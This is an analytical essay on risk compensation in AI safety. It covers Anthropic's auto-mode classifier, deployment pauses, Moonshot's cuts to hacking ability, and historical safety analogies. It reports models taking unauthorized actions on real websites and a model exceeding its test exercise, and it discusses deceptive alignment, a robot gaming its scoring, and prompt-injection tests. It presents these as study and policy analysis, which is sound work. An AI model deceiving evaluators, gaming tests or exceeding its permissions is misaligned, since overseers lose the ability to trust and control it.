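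Sandboxes took effort to set up, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many users preferred to switch off the prompts. In March 2026 the company added auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Its purpose, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, was to let users start a large task and walk away, which the old prompts had prevented, though they were safe.

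Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend the mode to most of its Claude apps. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the mode makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks running for hours. So in this case the developer did credit the safeguard for the added freedom.

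It also had evidence that the human check had largely stopped working. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before it started work, so they evidently could be critical when they read something properly.

To measure this, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through, each tester saw one prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run, and the testers did not know which behaviour the study was testing. Anthropic then compared their decisions with what auto mode did with the same commands.

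| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Adding a human check to auto mode would have stopped only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. People also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

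The testers weren't risking their own code, so developers working on real projects may do better than 13.6%. Anthropic was also testing its own product. But the gap is so wide that even a much more careful group of users would probably do worse than the automatic check.

Users appear to give back only part of that gain by running more commands. If dangerous commands are equally common in both modes, a user could run nearly eight times as many commands in auto mode before letting through as many dangerous ones as with manual approval. Companies' auto mode users produce only about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Some people increase their use more. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes Kai, a customer's engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding and often runs three or four sessions at once. Four sessions in auto mode would let through about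 half as many dangerous commands as one session with manual approval.

This calculation leaves out the harder work people may hand over once they can walk away, where mistakes could be more common or more serious. Anthropic's figures from real use are encouraging but less solid than the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs overall, and the two groups of users may do different work.

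Many users had this freedom before they had the safeguard. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed, and 43% of active users of the command-line version had written rules so broad that they allowed almost anything. These users resemble the liners that crossed the Atlantic at full speed in fog before they had radar. They were already taking few precautions, so auto mode should make them safer. Careful users who used to read every permission prompt might offset that gain.

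Commercial motives also favored auto mode. Longer runs make the product more valuable, and OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, also has an automatic reviewer. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Without auto mode, Anthropic would probably still have wanted longer unattended runs, but large companies might not have accepted them. Kai's employer considered it too dangerous to let engineers skip permission prompts, and he had started building his own checker before auto mode arrived.

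For one kind of attack, the model may provide more of the protection than the safeguard does. Anthropic commissioned a test in which web pages and files contained hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. None of the attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models with auto mode on, and only 0.09% succeeded on average with no checks. The models already resisted this kind of attack, so auto mode could add little protection.

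As people stop reading commands, they start to rely on the check, much as drivers in the partial automation trials grew less attentive over the weeks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Kai goes back to approving each step when his work touches other teams, so he takes the extra risk mainly where he would face the consequences himself.

### Pausing, then resuming with new safeguards

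In spring 2026 Anthropic was making training environments, the practice tasks its models learn from, faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of those in use and reinstated those only after repairing them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. The South Shields Committee had complained of mines that outgrew their air supply, and Anthropic slowed down when it saw a similar problem in its own work.

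After the July and August incidents, Anthropic stopped outside organisations' cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused some riskier training for several weeks. By the end of August, the tests and most of the training had restarted with new monitoring. OpenAI made similar changes. According to Fortune (2026), its new monitoring alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that both companies were slowing some releases or offering models to selected partners first, but neither was stopping.

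The restarts are good evidence that developers treat safeguards as a condition for going ahead, since work stopped for lack of them and resumed once they existed. The Army did something similar in 1934, when it grounded the air mail for a week and resumed flights with better-mounted instruments and a higher minimum cloud ceiling. It is less clear that the new AI safeguards are good enough. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to pass those tests.

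In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after its models took unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to the US government. This looks more like giving up performance for safety. Anthropic also promised more monitoring and more frequent reports, according to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026).

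Under the suspension, evaluations can't fully show how a model behaves with internet access. But the suspension doesn't affect customers' products, so it costs Anthropic little revenue. It may also be temporary, like the pauses in August.

### Moonshot cuts a model's hacking skill

Moonshot, a Beijing company, gave up some ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it was about to release. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its weights and run it, and Moonshot can't recall it afterwards. The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that British and American government testers had found that the previous model, Kimi K3, helped with hacking tasks without objecting.

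Moonshot had noticed that the new model's hacking skill grew during training, although nobody had set out to teach it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the skill came from security material in the general training data and from security exercises later in training. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then used its own test of exploiting real software flaws to compare the released model with a version trained without the cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

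| Model | Flaws exploited in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts removed 9.5 points of a 57-point rise, about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot accepted a lower score than DeepSeek's, which is some evidence against the idea that competition always pushes a developer to use everything it has. The sacrifice put little of its business at risk, however, because most customers pay for coding. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

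Besides improving safety, Moonshot would have wanted to look responsible. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and fears of AI-driven hacking were growing, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

In one respect, this is a case of a safeguard leading to more deployment. Moonshot made the cuts specifically for the open release, so the cuts helped make it acceptable to publish the weights, which the company planned to do by 4 November. But the version meant for download exploits more than twice as many flaws as K3 did, so compared with K3, the danger has grown even with the safeguard.

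Moonshot instead defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, so it does not extend what attackers can do. It also says that defenders with old, neglected code will benefit. Maier takes the argument seriously but notes that outsiders can't check the comparison, because the test is Moonshot's own. Even if the claim is true, a downloaded model lacks the filters that closed models come with, and no company can cut off its users.

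### When the risk is low because the model is limited

Safeguards cannot explain a deployment that would have been safe enough without them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) raised this possibility in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" in February to "low" in August. The reviewers' best guess was that the "low" rating was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to Anthropic's efforts to train good behaviour.

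If they are right, the safeguards had so far contributed little to the safety of these releases. A car that can't go faster than 30 km/h is fairly safe with poor brakes, and its safety record is little evidence of how the brakes would work at 100. The review is also limited because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing.

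METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI systems speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold that Anthropic set as an early warning. Aviation regulators can count engine shutdowns and act when the rate passes a limit, but METR, even with extensive private data, could not say for certain whether the models had crossed the threshold.

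## How far the historical cases carry over to AI

People who write about AI policy often draw opposite lessons from the same histories. Some see good brakes that turned frightening machines into ordinary ones. Others worry that good safety measures will lead a developer to release an AI system it would otherwise have kept back.

### Otis's elevator and other encouraging precedents

In Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), the company's president, Brad Smith, described how Elisha Otis won over a public that thought elevators too dangerous. At the New York World's Fair in 1854, Otis cut the cable holding his elevator above a crowd, and a safety brake caught the elevator at once. Smith wrote that cities could not have had tall buildings without elevators.

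Smith wanted similar "safety brakes" on AI systems that control electricity grids, water supplies and traffic. The government would decide which systems needed brakes. Developers would have to build in an off switch for use if a system behaved unexpectedly, and operators would have to test the switch regularly. The systems would run only in licensed data centres, whose operators could stop them if the first brake failed. Smith repeated the elevator comparison to a US Senate subcommittee that September. In GeekWire's *Microsoft president Brad Smith supports plan for AI safety brakes*, he backed licences for high-risk uses but said a system open to only a few companies would be "a huge step backwards".

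Otis's brake made elevators safer and also persuaded people to ride higher. Microsoft did not ask how much more people would hand over to AI once they trusted the safety brakes on it. An operator with such a brake might let AI control a power grid years earlier than without one, and would then depend on the brake working.

In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, published by The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford counts safety, like wealth, among the achievements of progress. People used to learn safety from disasters. Early X-ray technicians, for example, worked without shielding, and many lost hands to radiation damage. During the 20th century, products such as new drugs came to be tested before they were sold, and Crawford wants AI to continue that trend. He also thinks caution can go too far. He blames it for stunting nuclear power, and mentions a British commentator of the 1820s who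 hoped Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour. His history is sound, but he doesn't address what happens to total harm, and recorded deaths rose after the introduction of the miners' lamp, which was also progress.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety already puts "extremely strong" limits on how fast AI spreads in high-stakes uses. They had examined about 50 kinds of software that predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime, and most used decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool, which the company Epic sold to hospitals for detecting sepsis, did well in Epic's own tests but then missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly relying on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Self-driving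 cars took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of road testing only as far as safety allowed.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the slow adoption of AI in high-stakes settings as a reason to expect gradual change. But it also means that hospitals and road authorities are holding back, and Trammell's model predicts the biggest response to better safety where people hold back most. A reliable sepsis tool would presumably spread fast. That is fine if a medical regulator has checked it first, but coding agents had no such regulator and already run for hours without asking permission.

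### Safe enough for the developer

A developer weighs its own gains against its own losses, and a disaster would mostly hurt other people. In a made-up example, releasing a system is worth 100 to the developer and 150 to society as a whole, and a disaster would do 10,000 of harm to society, 1,000 of it to the developer.

| Chance of disaster | Developer's expected gain from release | Society's expected gain from release | Does the developer release it? |
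|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −100 | −1,850 | No |
| 5% | +50 | −350 | Yes |
| 1% | +90 | +50 | Yes |

The developer releases the system once the risk falls below 10%, but society benefits only if the risk is below 1.5%. Safety work that cuts the risk from 20% to 5% therefore leaves society worse off, because the developer would not have released the system at 20%.

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the dangerous valley problem. It ranks the problem third, roughly by expected harm, among four ways that work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) could backfire. The first two are speeding up AI's abilities more than its safety and making people think systems are safer than they are. The fourth is making a system obey someone who wants to misuse it.

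Most of the remedies Guest and colleagues propose for the valley don't involve changing the AI itself. Regulators could block releases that carry more risk than society accepts, and tight security could keep reckless groups from stealing a model and releasing it. They still expect alignment work to be very beneficial overall, provided that the governments and charities funding it choose projects that mainly reduce risk. Companies already have plenty of reason to pay for work that makes their products more useful.

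### The climber who asks for chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) go further in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because she would only fall from higher. They make the same argument about AI failures, by which they mean events that kill at least 10,000 people. If such a failure is going to happen, and a more powerful system does more damage when it fails, a safety measure that postpones the first failure makes it worse.

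They present this as a puzzle, an apparently sound argument with a conclusion hardly anyone accepts. They leave open whether it covers nuclear safety, but they exempt many ordinary precautions. Maintenance checklists, for example, don't obviously make aircraft more dangerous, and if checklists did help bring about larger planes and deadlier crashes, the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweighed that harm.

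Airline safety is good evidence against the claim that failure is certain, because the risk per passenger fell faster than traffic grew. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI safety can do the same, because fallible people have to carry it out, each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, and doing damage takes no precision. But fallible people also run airlines. The better objection to the comparison is that a single plane crash can kill a limited number of people, while the harm from an AI failure may have no such limit.

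The chalk argument also covers only the first failure. Besides delaying a failure, a safety measure can limit the damage, as a net does under a climber, and the years before a failure bring benefits and time for research. If the delay brings only more power, the argument works, which is a reason to choose safety measures carefully but not to refuse them.

### If only the careful developers slow down

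A 2026 forum post, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, argues that without regulation, safety research can also make a reckless company more likely to lead. Because safety methods are optional, cautious companies that adopt them slow down and fall behind reckless ones that don't. More capable companies improve faster, so the gap then widens.

The post's worry depends on safety slowing companies down. Some safety work does, such as Anthropic's month-long freeze on changes to its training environments. But human feedback training and automatic checks on coding agents made the products better, so even a reckless company has reason to copy them. Railways behaved similarly. Few fitted freight brakes before the law required it, except on steep lines, where the brakes paid for themselves. The post's worry therefore applies to burdensome safeguards,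 while risk compensation applies to useful ones. A law could deal with both, but it would need to require the burdensome safeguards and also limit what companies do with the useful ones.

Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity in 2026, agrees with the post's call for more restraint. But he disagrees with people who would abandon technical safety research to campaign for restraint, because even a slower developer has to learn how to make its systems safe.

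### Whether there is any restraint to loosen

Risk compensation happens only when people are holding back because of the risk. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* replied to Trammell in 2024 that AI developers weren't holding back, and perhaps never would be. If they are already going as fast as they can, safety work can't speed them up, so it only makes them safer.

Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but thought there was a good chance this would change if companies could build systems that promised enormous benefits and carried large risks. Events since then partly support his prediction. Anthropic showed restraint in its limited release of Mythos 5 and its pauses in training. But many users of coding agents were still switching off every check they could, so safeguards probably speed up the companies more than those users.

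The commenter also argued that safety research can create restraint. The developer most likely to press ahead is the one that thinks the risk is smallest, so research that brings everyone's estimates closer together makes a reckless release less likely. Trammell agreed and said that worry about risk compensation was a reason to make sure safety work has this effect. He would also rather improve the safety of mid-level systems that companies will release anyway than of powerful ones they are holding back out of fear, though he grants that there are other reasons to work on the powerful ones.

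Shared knowledge helps only if it is right, and the under-manager at Wallsend had judged the pit safe a few hours before it exploded.

### Learning from small failures

AI systems often fail in small ways, and developers can count many of these failures, such as dangerous commands that an automatic check blocks. Nobody has seen a catastrophic failure, so people have to estimate that risk from the small ones. Aviation regulators have a formula that converts altimeter errors into a chance of collision, but there is no accepted formula that converts an AI model's unauthorised actions on a website into a chance of losing control of the model.

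The closest case to AI is the uprate at Quad Cities, where years of smooth running at the old power gave little indication of how the plant would run at the higher one. Each more capable model is a similar step. Narayanan and Kapoor give a small example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which behaved erratically in long conversations because its developers evidently hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Car brakes are the least similar case, because crashes were common enough that it was clear within a few years that anti-lock brakes weren't saving lives overall.

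Guest and colleagues think it may have been good that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney misbehaved in public. Microsoft could probably have used existing training methods to make it less blatantly misaligned, but those methods might not have worked on more capable systems, and people would have learned less about the problem. If so, a safeguard that hides small failures without fixing their cause removes a warning like the wet steam that led operators at Quad Cities to look inside the reactor.

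*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals to copy the incident reporting used in nuclear power and aviation. Incident reporting would help, but only if people report their own mistakes, and the uneven figures from Southeast Asian air traffic control give some reason to doubt that they will.

### A hazard that may behave differently under test

The miners' lamp is the case least like AI, because firedamp burns the same way whether or not an inspector is in the pit, while an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested. A tester could reproduce the lamp's weakness in moving air with a fan.

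An AI model might behave well in a test and badly afterwards. Guest and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people scoring it. Training rewarded whatever looked like grasping, so the robot needn't have intended to deceive anyone. Guest and colleagues also discuss deceptive alignment, in which a model with the wrong goals behaves well in training so that its developer will release it. They called this hypothetical in 2023. By 2026 critics were asking whether developers had trained their models only to pass tests of good behaviour.

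Microsoft itself asked whether an AI system could work around its safety brake. It answered that outside testers had found GPT-4 and Claude, the leading models of early 2023, unable to evade human control. Those tests did not cover later models such as Mythos 5, which went beyond its exercise in the AISI test.

The closest historical case is the ocean liner Île de France's doubtful report that it had slowed down in fog, in which people supplied the misleading reading. The engineer who questioned the report checked the distance the ship had covered, much as aviation agencies check a plane's height without using its altimeter. For AI, the equivalent would be to record what models do in real use and keep the records where the models can't change them.

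*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) takes a different lesson from reactors. It argues that engineers learned from Chernobyl that adding a safety device to an unsafe design was not enough, and that developers should likewise build good values into a model's training from the start instead of correcting the model afterwards. This somewhat oversimplifies the history. American reactors have a more stable design, but they also rely on added devices such as emergency cooling, and the design of Chernobyl's shutdown rods made the accident worse. A safer design also doesn't stop people from using up the added safety, as reactor owners may do with accident-tolerant fuel.

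### Who bears the harm

For a large AI accident, the closest historical case is Chernobyl, which mostly endangered outsiders. The furthest is the private pilot who flies into cloud, because a crash would endanger the pilot too. AI developers are somewhere in between. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too, but they would bear only a tiny part of the total loss, so the dangerous valley remains.

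Smaller harms already fall on outsiders. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), named after Ralph Nader's book on car safety, argues that the AI industry should focus on present harms, which fall most heavily on marginalised people. It also says that people can judge a model's safety only as part of the system that uses it. The sepsis tool supports the second point, since it failed in hospitals but not in its developer's tests.

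Making developers pay for harm would narrow the valley. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurers have considerable potential to regulate AI companies, and finds little evidence that the largest companies would be unable to pay for the damage they cause. But courts probably wouldn't hold companies liable for some harms caused by many AI systems interacting, because it would be hard to show which system was responsible. Nuclear law avoids this problem by making the plant's operator liable, usually up to a limit and with compulsory insurance. An equivalent law for AI would first have to define who counts as the operator of a model that anyone can download.

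### Recovering from the worst failure

The Army could stop its air mail for a week and start again, so that case is about as unlike a feared AI catastrophe as any of them. Chernobyl is the most similar, but even after that accident, Soviet engineers could change the rods in their other reactors.

The biggest difference between AI and the historical cases is that people might not recover from an early AI disaster. The path Trammell describes for flying, with more deaths at first and fewer later, is acceptable only if people can survive the early disasters and learn from them. Carlsmith worries about systems that could kill or disempower everyone, in which case there would be no later improvements.

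Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with this view. They expect AI to spread over decades, under human control, and would rather make society resilient than plan around one final disaster. If they are right, the older cases are a better guide. Either way, it makes sense to keep mistakes reversible. Guest and colleagues recommend that developers keep models on their own computers and offer access over the internet, so that they can change or withdraw the models later. Moonshot can't do that with models whose weights it has published.

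### How much more there is to gain

Trammell compares heroin with alcohol. Heroin is apparently more enjoyable, but far fewer people use it, presumably because it is so dangerous. If it were as safe as alcohol, its use would soar. Airliners are at the other extreme, since there is little left to gain from flying them recklessly, and they are the furthest case from AI.

Nineteenth-century British coal mining is the closest historical case to AI, because the workforce roughly quadrupled and cancelled out the fall in each miner's risk. AI use could easily grow that much, and if it did, the risk per task would have to fall by three-quarters just to keep total harm constant. In some uses, such as translation, there is little to gain from taking more risk once the output is accurate. But companies also want systems that can do new kinds of work, and nobody knows where the gains from that run out.

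### Who sets the limit

AI developers mostly write their own safety thresholds and can rewrite them. In this respect, the most similar case is ships in fog before traffic lanes became compulsory, when captains chose their speed and courts judged it after a collision. Aircraft spacing is the least similar, because a regulator sets the acceptable risk and other agencies check the planes.

Some laws now apply to AI, including California's SB 53, which places certain obligations on developers of the most advanced models. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) presents aviation as the example to follow and says regulation contributed to a more than 1,000-fold improvement in safety. Better engines and navigation contributed too, but the rules determined how much of their benefit airlines could use to fly further and with less distance between planes. Carlsmith wants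 AI companies to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear plants or airliners, and to have a neutral third party certify it before they go ahead, which is "vastly more" than they have to do now. Crawford fears a regulator that approves nothing, as he thinks happened with nuclear power, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did approve many reactor power increases.

Carlsmith thinks the harder problem is that a national regulator can't bind other countries, but he uses made-up numbers to show that it may not be hopeless. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is rushing, you have reason to rush too. If it is going slowly, rushing would raise the risk by 40 percentage points, so you would probably go slowly. Each side has reason to do what the other does,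 unless it thinks the danger is imaginary and rushes anyway.

Safety research could upset this balance. Suppose it cut the risk from rushing to 15% and the risk from going slowly to 5%. Rushing would then add only 10 percentage points of risk, which a government might accept to lead. If both governments rushed, the risk would be about 15%, higher than the 10% they faced before the research. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), whose work Gan summarises, find something similar in a model of two competing firms. The firms keep racing when the risk is low but not when it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold to a slower pace.

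The Dover Strait is a hopeful precedent for monitoring compliance, because shore radar let Britain and France see any ship going the wrong way. Tracking computing power might make AI development visible in a similar way, because training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of chips, which Carlsmith notes come from a very specific supply chain.
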